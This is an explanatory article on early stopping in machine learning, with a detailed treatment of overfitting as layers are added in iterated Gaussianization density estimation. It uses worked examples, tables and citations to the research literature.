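# Early stopping as capacity control in deep and iterated learning models

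## Capacity, overfitting and early stopping

Early stopping is a way to keep a machine learning model from fitting noise by ending training before the model matches its training data as closely as it could. It applies to models trained in repeated steps, whether each step fits a new layer on top of the previous ones or slightly adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size. Each step fits the model more closely to the training data, which contain noise as well as regularities. After enough steps, the model begins to fit the noise, and its predictions on new data get worse while its fit to the training data keeps improving.

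In *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville call early stopping probably the most common form of regularization in the field. Regularization is any change to a learning method meant to lower its error on new data, even if the method then fits the training data less well.

### Training data, capacity and overfitting

A model's training error is its average error on the training data, the examples it was fitted to. Users care about the generalization error, the error to expect on fresh examples from the same source. Practitioners cannot compute this exactly, so they estimate it from two sets of examples kept out of the fitting. Validation data guide decisions such as when to stop training. Test data are used only once, after every decision is final, to measure the model's error. The training error cannot replace either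 estimate. According to the *Generalization* section of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the model depends on the training set, so its error there is a biased estimate of its error elsewhere.

Capacity is the range of patterns, noise included, that a model can fit. *Generalization*, a 2026 Boston University course lecture, illustrates this by fitting polynomials to ten points by least squares. The points are evenly spaced in x between 0 and 1, and each y value is sin(2πx) plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20. A constant or a straight line misses the shape of the curve, while a cubic follows its rise and fall well. A polynomial of order 9 has ten coefficients, so it passes through all ten points and its training error is zero, but it swings widely between them because it also fits the random errors. On new points from the same source, the cubic has the lowest error.

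A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training sample and its error on new data rises. A gap between training and validation error does not by itself show overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the best predictive models in deep learning often perform far better on training data than on held-out data. For early stopping, the warning sign is a rise in held-out error.

Statisticians describe the same trade in terms of bias and variance. Imagine drawing many samples of ten points and refitting the polynomial each time. Bias is the distance between the average of the fitted curves and the true curve. Variance is how much the individual curves scatter around their average. For squared error the parts add up:

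expected error on a new point = bias² + variance + noise

In the example, the noise term is 0.20², or 0.04, and no model can remove it. The straight line has high bias and low variance, while the order-9 polynomial has low bias and high variance. As capacity grows, bias falls and variance rises, so in the classical picture the error on new data follows a U-shaped curve.

The order-9 polynomial includes every cubic as a special case, since its coefficients above order 3 could all be zero. It does worse only because least squares, run to completion, uses every coefficient to reduce the training error.

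### Layer count and training time

An iterated learner is a model built or trained by repeating one kind of update, either adding a layer or taking a training step. Layer count is the number of transforms stacked in the model, and training time is the number of steps or epochs (passes through the training data) completed. Early stopping can limit layer count or training time.

Four families of iterated learner are relevant here. Some stacks grow layer by layer, with each new layer fitted to the output of the layers below it, which then stay fixed. A 2011 paper on one of these, iterated Gaussianization, raised the question of how many layers are too many. Boosting builds a predictor as a sum of simple ones, each of which corrects the errors of those before it, so each new term corresponds to a new layer. Gradient descent on a fixed network updates all layers together, and each step moves the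 weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in stages from a random start, are also fixed networks trained by gradient descent, and the particular concern with them is that they come to reproduce their training examples.

Layer count and training time are easy to confuse. When all the layers of a fifty-layer network learn together, the layer count stays at fifty and only training time increases. A diffusion model repeats its noise-removal step many times to make one picture, but these repetitions happen after training and do not fit the model to data. Some learners increase both, for instance a stack in which gradient descent trains each new layer for a while before the next one is added.

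When earlier layers stay fixed, a nine-layer stack contains the whole six-layer model, so deleting the top three layers recovers it. Gradient descent overwrites its weights at each step, so returning to an earlier model requires a saved copy. A model with fewer layers is also smaller and needs less computation to run, whereas a network stopped at epoch 6 is the same size as one trained to epoch 600.

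### Stopping on held-out data

The usual way to choose the stopping point is hold-out stopping, and it works the same way for either counter:

1. Set aside part of the available data for validation and fit the model only on the rest.
2. After each repetition, or every few, measure the error on the validation data.
3. If that error is the lowest so far, save a copy of the model and set a counter to zero. If not, add one to the counter.
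4. Stop when the counter reaches a number fixed in advance, the patience.
5. Throw away the current model and restore the saved copy.

Step 4 needs a patience because validation errors fluctuate in practice. The simplest recipe in the literature has no patience. It checks the error every few epochs and stops the first time it is higher than at the previous check. *Early Stopping*, a widely used 1998 guide by Prechelt, describes this recipe and explains why it falls short. When one small network was learning to classify glass, its validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, long after a first deep dip at epoch 45.

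Here is an invented run with a patience of 3.

| Epoch | Validation error | Best so far | Epochs without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 3: stop, restore epoch 6 |

Epoch 8 improves on epoch 7 but not on the best value, so the count continues. With a patience of 1, the run would have ended at epoch 4 with the model from epoch 3, whose error was 0.58. Suppose a tenth epoch would have reached 0.50. A run with a patience of 3 stops before that epoch. Raising the patience to 4 is enough to reach it, but also lengthens every run in which no such improvement occurs. Many implementations also ignore tiny gains. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes a version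 in which the error must fall by more than some small amount ε to count as an improvement.

Early stopping takes less computation than other ways of choosing capacity. Comparing penalties on the size of the weights normally requires training a separate model for each penalty strength. With early stopping, a single run is enough to compare every training time up to its full length. It adds only the validation checks and storage for one spare copy of the model.

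Early stopping uses up data because the validation examples are held out of training. In *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow and his co-authors describe two ways to train on those examples afterward. The first is to train a new model on all the data for as long as the first run needed. A larger data set has more weight updates in each epoch, so it is unclear whether to match the number of updates or the number of epochs. The second is to continue training the restored model on all the data until the loss on the old validation examples falls below the training loss at the moment of stopping, which may never happen.

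Choosing the lowest score also introduces a statistical bias. The 0.52 in the table is the lowest of nine noisy scores, so part of it is luck. The Boston University lecture simulates this effect with an analyst who fits many variants of a polynomial, scores each on the same six held-out points and reports the best score. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true error of the chosen model stopped improving after about five tries. The reported error kept falling, and by twenty tries it was below the noise level, which is lower than any model's true error can be. Early stopping selects among epochs or layers in the same way, so a separate test set is needed to measure the chosen model's error.

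### Available and used capacity

A network with millions of weights can express a very large range of functions with different settings of those weights, and stopping its training at epoch 6 does not change that range. Goodfellow and his co-authors call this range the network's representational capacity in *Machine Learning Basics*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook. Its effective capacity is what the learning algorithm can reach, which may be smaller because training does not in practice find the best function in the range.

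Adding a layer normally raises available capacity, and used capacity also rises once the layer fits the data. A training step raises only used capacity.

The simplest argument for the second claim is geometric. If no gradient is longer than G, then τ steps with learning rate ε, which scales each step, can move the weights at most τεG from their initial values. A short run can therefore reach only the functions given by weights near the initial ones, even if the network can express many others.

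In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined a measure of used capacity called effective model complexity. It is the largest number of training examples on which a procedure reaches, on average, close to zero training error. They used an error of 0.1 as the threshold, a choice they call heuristic. The measure depends on the whole training procedure, including training time, as well as the network. The same network might fit a few hundred examples after ten epochs and tens of thousands after a thousand.

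A formula exists for a simpler setting, gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Here the training data separate into independent directions, and the model fits direction k at its own speed λₖ. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) gives the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of directions in use, at training time t:

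edf(t) = Σₖ (1 − exp(−tλₖ))

The sum starts at zero and grows throughout training. For two directions with speeds 1 and 0.01, the first contributes 0.99 and the second 0.05 at t = 5, so the model uses about one of its two degrees of freedom. At t = 500 it uses nearly both. The formula assumes that the speeds stay fixed during training, which is at best approximately true of a real deep network.

Stopping at t = 5 was wise if the slow direction is mostly noise, but if that direction carries part of the true pattern, the model has failed to learn it. This fits the advice in Dive into Deep Learning that early stopping is crucial when labels are noisy or outcomes are inherently variable, as with predicting which patients will die, and tends to help little when labels are clean and the classes are truly separable.

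### Kinds of evidence

Claims about early stopping rest on four kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2024) derives a limit on the number of training steps for a two-layer network, set at the point where further progress in fitting balances the growing statistical complexity. But the assumptions tend to be narrow, and bounds of this type are often loose. A theorem can establish that a good stopping point exists without showing whether it lies at epoch 40 or epoch 400 for a particular network.

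Researchers can calculate a model's error exactly at every moment of training if they choose a simple enough model, though this makes it less realistic. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) analyzes a model that is linear in its weights and works on fixed random transformations of the input. The best time to stop is when the sum of the bias and variance parts of the error stops falling, which happens earlier when the data are noisier. This explains why early stopping helps in that model, but applying the result to a deep network requires further argument.

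In experiments on real networks, Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of many sizes for up to 4,000 epochs, in some runs with a fifth of the training labels deliberately made wrong. Medium-sized networks, those just able to fit the training set, did best when training stopped early, but the results differed for smaller and larger networks. An experiment like this can refute a general rule with one counterexample, but it cannot show that a rule holds beyond the data sets, sizes and noise levels it covered.

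The use of early stopping in practice shows that the method is usable and that people trust it. *Fingerprinting New Physics with Effective Field Theories* (2025), a particle-physics paper, trains each network until its validation loss has gone a set number of epochs without a new minimum, then restores the weights from the best epoch. The stated reason is that any fixed number of epochs would leave a flexible network either undertrained or overfitted. But people also stop early to save money, since a large model can occupy eight or more processors for days, and a team that stops for that reason never does the longer run that would show whether more training would have improved the model.

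## Why a deep enough stack of layers fits noise

For networks that sort inputs into two classes, theorists can say roughly how much available capacity an extra layer adds. They measure capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can shatter. A family shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some member of the family reproduces all the labels. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

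### The worst-case bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks whose units compute functions made of straight pieces. The most common such unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Write W for the number of weights, L for the number of layers and d(W, L) for the largest VC dimension that any such network can have. They proved that

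c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · WL log W

where c and C are fixed constants. Apart from the logarithms, the bound grows as the number of weights times the depth. In a stack whose layers all have the same number of weights, extra layers increase both factors, so doubling the layer count roughly quadruples the bound.

Depth matters because of how the construction behind the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. There are n weights with m digits each. Every input specifies one weight and one digit position, and the network outputs the digit at that position. The digits can be set to give all mn inputs any labels, so a thousand weights of twenty digits can store 20,000 arbitrary labels. Each block of five layers extracts only the next few digits, so a deeper network can read more digits from each weight. Depth brings no such gain in networks with piecewise-constant units,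 where the VC dimension grows as W log W regardless of the number of layers.

This count does not fully explain overfitting. The lower bound concerns a network built by hand, and nothing in the proof suggests that training on real data would find such weights. It measures how much capacity is available, but overfitting depends on how much of it the trained network uses. The upper bound can guarantee that training error is close to true error only when the training examples far outnumber the VC dimension. For a network with a million weights in ten layers, WL is ten million before the logarithm, which is more than the number of examples in most training sets. Yet large networks that can fit even random labels often predict well on new data. The bound also has no term for the amount of noise or signal in the data, so it cannot be used to find the layer at which the harm begins. Finding that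 layer requires a model simple enough to follow layer by layer.

### How iterated Gaussianization works

In 2000 Chen and Gopinath, in *Gaussianization*, proposed a way to estimate a probability density, the function that gives how thickly data lie around each point. Direct estimates work poorly in many dimensions because the sample points lie far apart, so a region big enough to contain several of them is too big to show detail. Chen and Gopinath instead looked for an invertible map G that turns the data into a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction and no dependence between the coordinates. Given such a map, the change-of-variables formula yields the density of the original data:

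p(x) = g(G(x)) · |det ∇G(x)|

Here g is the standard Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much G stretches or squeezes space around x.

In one dimension, the map is Ψ(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where F(x) is the fraction of the data below x and Φ is the same function for the standard Gaussian. It sends each data point to the Gaussian value at the same percentile. For example, if 97.7 percent of the data lie below x, then Ψ(x) is 2, because 97.7 percent of a standard Gaussian lies below 2.

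In several dimensions it is not enough to reshape each coordinate separately, since every coordinate can look Gaussian while the coordinates still depend on one another. The remedy is to turn the axes and reshape again, many times over. Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011), in *Iterative Gaussianization*, wrote one layer as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = R⁽ᵏ⁾ Ψ⁽ᵏ⁾(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

where Ψ⁽ᵏ⁾ reshapes every coordinate into a standard Gaussian and R⁽ᵏ⁾ rotates the result. Chen and Gopinath had chosen each linear transformation so as to make the coordinates as independent as possible, which takes a great deal of computation. Laparra and colleagues showed that a very wide class of rotations would do, including random ones.

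Their argument tracks the negentropy J, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution of the data to the standard Gaussian. It is the average over the data of log [p(x)/g(x)], and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Call the distribution of a single coordinate a marginal, with density pᵢ. Multiplying and dividing by the product of the marginals inside the logarithm splits J into two parts:

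J = I + Jm

I = average of log [p(x) / Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ)]

Jm = Σᵢ average of log [pᵢ(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)]

I measures the dependence between the coordinates, and Jm, the marginal negentropy, measures how far the separate coordinates are from Gaussian. Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, so neither can be negative. The effect of a layer follows in three steps:

1. Ψ acts on one coordinate at a time, so it leaves I unchanged. The same stretching factor multiplies p(x) and the product of the marginals, and it cancels in their ratio.
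2. After an exact Ψ every coordinate is standard Gaussian, so Jm is zero. J has fallen by exactly the old value of Jm.
3. The rotation leaves J unchanged, because a standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle.

Therefore J(RΨ(x)) = J(x) − Jm(x), whatever the rotation.

The choice of rotation affects how much negentropy the next layer can remove, because turning the axes moves negentropy between the dependence I and the marginal part Jm. Take two standard Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.8. Their J is 0.51 nats, all of it dependence, so reshaping each coordinate separately removes none of it. A rotation by 45 degrees produces independent coordinates with variances 1.8 and 0.2. All 0.51 nats are now marginal, and one reshaping removes them. A rotation by 15 degrees produces variances of 1.4 and 0.6 and makes only 0.09 nats marginal. A random rotation usually exposes part of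 the total, but repeated random rotations cannot stall before the distribution is Gaussian, because a theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that a distribution whose projection onto every direction is standard Gaussian is itself standard Gaussian.

### How many layers the exact method needs

Convergence can be slow. Laparra and colleagues measured it on 10,000 points from a rotated, cube-shaped uniform distribution. They compared random rotations with two kinds computed from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds axes along which the data are uncorrelated, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds axes along which they are as independent as possible. In two dimensions the method needed on average 14 layers with random rotations, 7 with PCA and 3 with ICA. In sixteen dimensions it needed 139, 73 and 22. But the ICA runs in sixteen dimensions took more than an hour, and the others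 less than a second.

*On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* (Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) explains why the number of layers needed grows with dimension. It considers the easiest case, a Gaussian in D dimensions with correlated coordinates. The Gaussian's covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations, has D(D+1)/2 free entries, but with random rotations each layer can adjust only D scales, one for each axis. An exact fit therefore needs at least (D+1)/2 layers, or 5.5 in ten dimensions.

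An approximate fit needs a number of layers that grows in the same way. For Gaussian data already close to standard, and with random rotations, the expected remaining J after L layers is about

J_L ≈ (1 − 2/(D+2))^L · J₀

The proof shows that layers of this kind cannot do better than this on average, and close to the goal they do about this well. The fraction 2/(D+2) comes from counting the directions in which the covariance matrix can differ from the identity. With the total variance fixed, there are (D−1)(D+2)/2 such directions, and D−1 of them lie on the diagonal, where a layer can correct them. A random rotation spreads the discrepancy evenly over all the directions, so the diagonal receives on average a share of 2/(D+2).

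In ten dimensions, each layer removes a sixth of the remaining J, so cutting J to 37 percent of its starting value takes between five and six layers. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the same cut takes more than 1,500 layers.

Real data can need fewer layers than this. Draxler and colleagues rescaled images of handwritten digits to sizes from 2 × 2 to 28 × 28 pixels. The number of layers they needed, extrapolated from stacks of 64 layers, grew about linearly up to 10 × 10 pixels and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to the extra pixels of a larger image mostly following from the others, which makes random projections less Gaussian and gives each layer more to remove. Progress is also slow because each layer reshapes every coordinate on its own. In coupling flows, a related kind of model, each layer reshapes half of the coordinates in a way that depends on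 the other half. On near-Gaussian data, such a layer roughly halves J whatever the dimension.

### What a finite sample changes

None of this causes overfitting when the marginals are exact, because every layer then lowers J or leaves it unchanged, and the limit is the true density. Chen and Gopinath's convergence proof assumes perfect reshaping, which they justify by letting the number of samples go to infinity. They note that in practice F is unknown, so the user has to estimate it from the training data.

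Laparra and colleagues ran into this problem when using their iterative method. They pointed out that each iteration, a linear transformation followed by a squashing function for each coordinate, performs the same operations as a hidden layer in a neural network. Enough iterations will make any data set fully Gaussian, and a neural network with that many layers would overfit. They reported that their method also needs an early stopping criterion to generalize well, which they called a form of regularization and left for future study. They gave no measurements or mechanism, but the mechanism can be derived from their formulas.

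Let q be the density that the fitted stack assigns to a point x. Rotations do not stretch space, so only the reshaping steps contribute to the determinant, and log q is a sum with one term per layer:

log q(x) = log g(x) + Σₖ Σᵢ log [p̂ᵢ(xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) / g(xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here p̂ᵢ is the marginal that layer k estimated from the training data for coordinate i. Each new layer multiplies the previous density estimate by the ratio of the estimated marginals to Gaussian ones. Now average one layer's term over new data, whose true marginals at that layer are pᵢ. Since p̂ᵢ/g equals (pᵢ/g) · (p̂ᵢ/pᵢ), the result is

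change in J on new data = −Jm + E

E = Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̂ᵢ)

E, the error in estimating the marginals, is never negative. A layer improves the model on new data only when Jm is larger than E. In the first layers of a stack fitted to strongly non-Gaussian data, Jm is usually much larger than E. As the data approach the Gaussian, Jm shrinks toward zero, but E stays about the same because it depends mainly on the sample size and on how flexible the marginal estimates are. Once Jm falls below E, extra layers make the model worse on new data.

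This crossing is not visible in the training score. Each layer's estimates partly fit chance features of the sample, so the layer appears to gain about Jm + E on the points it was fitted to. If the data are already perfectly Gaussian, Jm is zero, and another layer raises the training score by about E and lowers the score on new data by about E.

The size of E depends on the estimator. Laparra and colleagues used cumulative histograms to avoid assuming anything about the shape of the data. They noted that a parametric form, a curve with a few adjustable numbers, might avoid overfitting but would be less flexible. Meng, Song and colleagues (2020) also listed marginal estimation among the method's practical weaknesses in *Gaussianization Flows*, since kernel density estimates, which smooth the sample with a chosen bandwidth, can be inaccurate and hard to tune. Under a common large-sample rule,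 each free parameter adds 1/(2n) nats to E, where n is the number of training points. A histogram with b bins has b − 1 free parameters, because its bin probabilities must sum to one.

### An invented example with a best depth

As an invented example, suppose the data have D = 10 dimensions, the sample has 10,000 points and each marginal estimate is a histogram with 50 bins. Estimation error then adds about 10 × 49 / 20,000 = 0.0245 nats per layer. Suppose also that J starts at 0.5 nats and each layer removes 2/(D+2) = 1/6 of what remains.

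| Layers | J left with exact marginals | Accumulated estimation error | Total on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.4167 | 0.0245 | 0.4412 |
| 3 | 0.2894 | 0.0735 | 0.3629 |
| 6 | 0.1674 | 0.1470 | 0.3144 |
| 7 | 0.1395 | 0.1715 | 0.3110 |
| 8 | 0.1163 | 0.1960 | 0.3123 |
| 12 | 0.0561 | 0.2940 | 0.3501 |
| 20 | 0.0130 | 0.4900 | 0.5030 |

The best depth is about 7 layers. An eighth would remove a sixth of 0.1395 nats, or 0.0233, but add 0.0245. A stack of 20 layers almost completely Gaussianizes the data, yet it does slightly worse on new data than a standard Gaussian with no layers.

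The table depends on some strong assumptions. The rate of one sixth holds for nearly standard Gaussian data and random rotations. A starting value of 0.5 nats only loosely counts as nearly standard, and non-Gaussian data would follow a different rate. The calculation also assumes that the layers' errors add up.

That assumption is reasonable when every layer is fitted to the same training points. After a layer fits chance patterns in the sample, the training points look Gaussian along its axes, but new points are slightly distorted there. The next layer cannot repair this distortion because it is fitted to the same training points, which don't show it. In a very deep stack, different layers must fit some of the same chance patterns, so the errors would grow more slowly than the table shows.

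If each layer were trained on fresh points, the distortion from earlier layers would show up in the data and count as part of Jm, so later layers could correct some of it. If they removed it at the same rate of one sixth, the total would fall toward 6 × 0.0245 = 0.147 nats and stay there. This would require 10,000 new points per layer. Draxler and colleagues also note that using a different batch of data for each layer would avoid overfitting in their experiments. They nevertheless reused one set of 60,000 points, and found no problem over the 64 layers that they trained with heavily damped reshaping.

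The best depth also depends on the sample size and the estimator. With 100,000 points instead of 10,000, the estimation error added by each layer falls to 0.00245 nats and the best depth rises from 7 to about 20. With 10,000 points but a mean and a variance in place of each histogram, each layer adds 0.001 nats and the best depth is about 25. The total error there is about 0.03 nats, a tenth of the best value in the table. This result depends on the example's assumption that the data differ from a standard Gaussian only in their covariance. If some coordinates had two peaks, layers that fit only a mean and a variance could not remove them, however many were stacked.

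Higher dimension hurts because each layer has more marginals to estimate and removes a smaller share of J. In the example, a layer is worth adding only while the remaining J exceeds 0.147 nats. With 100 dimensions and the same histograms and sample size, the same formula gives a threshold of about 12.5 nats. That value is far outside the range where the rate formula is accurate, so it shows only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

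Damping is another way to reduce how much noise each layer fits. *Sliced Iterative Normalizing Flows* (Dai and Seljak, 2020) mixes each reshaping function ψ with the identity, using (1 − α)ψ(x) + αx with α between 0 and 1. On one tabular data set, larger values of α gave better density estimates on test data but required more layers.

If the departures from the Gaussian are small, a damped layer, which goes only a fraction s = 1 − α of the way, removes (2s − s²)Jm and adds s²E. At s = 0.1 it removes 19 percent as much as a full layer and adds 1 percent as much. The damped layer is therefore worth adding until Jm falls to about E/19, whereas a full layer stops being useful when Jm falls to E. This calculation treats one layer at a time. Damping slows overfitting but does not eliminate E.

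### Spurious projections

The example used random rotations. Choosing them from the data instead makes progress faster in the early layers but adds another source of error. Most methods look for the axes along which the data appear least Gaussian, because reshaping along those axes can remove the most negentropy. In a finite sample, some axis will look non-Gaussian by chance, and a search over all axes is likely to find it.

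Draxler and colleagues demonstrated this with 60,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size and dimension of the CIFAR-10 image data set. Since the points already came from the target distribution, there was nothing left to learn. They used gradient descent to search for an axis along which the points would resemble a distribution with two separate peaks. After 64 steps, they found one where the histogram of the points dipped in the middle. The distance to the two-peaked distribution was 0.03 along this axis, compared with 0.1 along a random axis, where the histogram was close to the usual bell curve.

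*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows mathematically how much freedom such a search has. When the dimension far exceeds the number of points, some projections of structureless Gaussian data can mimic any distribution.

With more points than dimensions, the freedom shrinks but does not vanish. *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (Montanari and Zhou, 2022) measures it by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into another. For n points in d dimensions, both large, the least Gaussian projection lies at a distance of √(d/n) from the standard Gaussian. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this is about 0.23. The distance goes to zero only as n/d grows without limit, so even a large sample can contain misleading axes.

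By this measure, the most extreme projection has one peak. It is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.23 instead of 1, along the axis where the sample is most spread out. PCA finds that axis, so a simple correction of variances can have the same problem. Draxler and colleagues cite a result that no method can reliably recover the principal axes when the dimension is a fixed fraction of the sample size, without further assumptions about the data.

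As a rule, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss on new data, where n is the number of training points. A layer that computes the principal axes and rescales each of them fits the whole covariance matrix, which has about 4.7 million free entries in 3,072 dimensions. With 60,000 points of truly Gaussian data, this adds about 39 nats. Rescaling along 3,072 random axes adds about 0.026 nats.

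Learned rotations do harm mainly in late layers. In early layers, the real structure in the data is far larger than any accident of sampling, so reshaping the least Gaussian axis is useful. Once those layers have removed that structure, the search can find only accidents. If the layer then fits a two-peaked histogram along the chosen axis, it squeezes together the points in the sparse middle and spreads out those in the peaks. New points are densest in the middle, because their true distribution is Gaussian, so the layer pushes them too close together there. This makes the training data more Gaussian but new data less so.

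Dai and Seljak had seen signs of this in their method, which chooses axes by the Wasserstein distance between the current samples and the target. They drew two samples from the same Gaussian and searched for the axis on which the samples differed most. They found a large difference when there were few points and many dimensions, even though the true difference was zero.

In a model that generated images of handwritten digits, the distance reached this noise level after about 2,000 one-dimensional reshapings, and continuing to 200,000 did not noticeably improve the images. Dai and Seljak described the late axes as nearly random and the method as inefficient at that stage, a milder conclusion than that of Draxler and colleagues. Both conclusions can hold if the late axes are random with respect to the true distribution but still depend on the training sample. Small errors can then add up to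 a worse density estimate for new data while the generated images look much the same.

Random rotations remove the errors that come from choosing axes, since a rotation drawn independently of the data does not favor the axes where the sample is most unusual. The error E in the marginals remains, because each histogram still comes from a finite sample. A stack with random rotations can therefore still overfit, as in the example, though much more slowly than a stack that keeps searching for axes after no structure is left.

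Random rotations are safe and slow for the same reason. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that, under mild conditions on the data, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional points are nearly Gaussian. A random axis is therefore equally unlikely to show false structure or much of any real structure.

Learned axes perform better than random ones when the stack ends in time. On the handwritten digits, Dai and Seljak needed about a hundredth as many reshapings with learned axes as with random ones. They also compared density estimates on two particle-physics data sets, adding layers until the score on validation data stopped improving. On one set, the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better, was 19.00 nats with learned axes and 24.59 with random rotations. On the other, it was 14.26 with learned axes and 25.41 with random rotations. But they capped the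 number of optimization steps in the search for axes at the number of points divided by the number of dimensions, so on very small samples the axes stayed almost random.

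## Experiments on when to stop adding layers

One can test whether a stack overfits as it deepens by growing it well past its best depth, measuring the error on held-out data after every layer, and looking for the layer at which the error starts to rise. Researchers have used held-out data to decide when to stop growing networks since around 1970, but the 2011 experiments on iterated Gaussianization measured something other than held-out error.

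### Layers to convergence in the 2011 experiments

Laparra and colleagues tested convergence on 10,000 points from a rotated cube in every even dimension from 2 to 16. The true negentropy of this distribution is known, so they could check the stack's progress against it. They repeated each run on five independent samples, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of layers.

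| Dimensions | Random | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 ± 3 | 7 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 |
| 4 | 44 ± 6 | 33 ± 6 | 11 ± 1 |
| 8 | 92 ± 4 | 54 ± 23 | 16 ± 1 |
| 12 | 118 ± 10 | 44 ± 5 | 21 ± 2 |
| 16 | 139 ± 10 | 73 ± 36 | 22 ± 1 |

With random rotations, the method needs between 7 and 12 layers per dimension, so the number of layers grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, as the later theory for Gaussian data predicts. The PCA layer counts are much less regular. In 16 dimensions their standard deviation is half their average, so it isn't safe to fix the number of PCA layers in advance. Laparra and colleagues still used PCA in all their later experiments because ICA takes far longer to run.

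These counts show when the training points became Gaussian, but the density estimate may have been best at a different depth. Each layer in 16 dimensions fits 16 histograms, so the random stacks averaged 2,224 histograms and the ICA stacks 352. If every histogram adds some estimation error, the random stacks have many more chances to fit noise, although ICA also fits its axes to the data. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of stack on new points.

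### Criteria that detect convergence

Laparra and colleagues proposed two criteria for when to stop adding layers. The first is the cumulative reduction in negentropy, which is easy to estimate because each layer's contribution, Jm, is a sum of one-dimensional quantities. This total rises steeply at first and flattens once there is little negentropy left to remove. The second is Székely and Rizzo's 2005 test of whether the data are jointly Gaussian, which compares the distances between data points with those expected for a Gaussian. The user stops when the test no longer rejects Gaussianity.

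Using both criteria protects against a rare failure of PCA. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each is already standard Gaussian, PCA leaves the axes where they are and the next layer changes nothing, even when the joint distribution is far from Gaussian. The running total then flattens as it would at convergence, but the Gaussianity test can still reject Gaussianity. Laparra and colleagues checked both criteria at every layer and never encountered this case.

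Both criteria use the points that the layers were fitted to, so they detect convergence but not overfitting. In the invented ten-dimensional stack, whose best depth was 7 layers, a user who stops only when a layer would remove less than 0.001 nats of true negentropy builds about 25 layers. If the layers' errors add up as the example assumes, the total error on new data is then about 0.62 nats, which is twice the error at the best depth and worse than the 0.50 nats of a standard Gaussian with no layers.

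The paper has no held-out curve to support its remark about generalization. Its convergence plots show the running total and the test result at each layer, but only for the fitted sample. The closest evidence is an experiment that classified pixels in satellite images as urban or not, using 500 to 2,500 pixels for training and 10,000 others for testing. The method did about as well as a support-vector classifier on the smallest training sets and better from about 750 pixels upward. This shows that the density estimate needs enough data, but the experiment did not vary the number of layers.

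A rule based on training data can still guard against overfitting if it penalizes each layer for what it fits. A layer's apparent gain on the training points is about Jm + E, where E is the estimation error. The layer helps on new data only when Jm exceeds E, so it is worth keeping only when its apparent gain exceeds 2E. At 1/(2n) nats of error per fitted parameter, 2E is 1/n nats per parameter. The Akaike information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models on their training data, applies the same penalty. In the invented example, 2E is 0.049 nats and the eighth layer's apparent gain is only 0.0233 + 0.0245 = 0.0478 nats, so the rule stops at 7 layers, which is the best depth. The calculation fails for layers that search for their axes, because the search fits noise that the parameter count leaves out.

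Geostatisticians, who model quantities such as ore grades across a deposit, have a stopping rule that accounts for the spurious non-Gaussian axes that any search of a finite sample finds. *Geostatistics in the presence of multivariate complexities* (Abulkhair, Dowd and Xu, 2022) describes it as part of the projection pursuit multivariate transform, a close relative of iterated Gaussianization that reshapes the data along the least Gaussian axis it can find. The rule uses random resampling to estimate how non-Gaussian the least Gaussian axis would look by chance in a sample of the same size. The algorithm stops when the non-Gaussianity of the least Gaussian axis in the real data falls to a chosen percentile of the chance values.

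Convergence is the right target for some purposes. Laparra, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization*, use the method to measure how strongly variables depend on one another. They add up the dependence each layer removes. Stopping too soon would leave part of it uncounted, so they let a convergence criterion set the number of layers. With 10,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, their estimates were off by 1.55 percent on average. For a heavy-tailed Student distribution in ten dimensions, the error was 33 percent.

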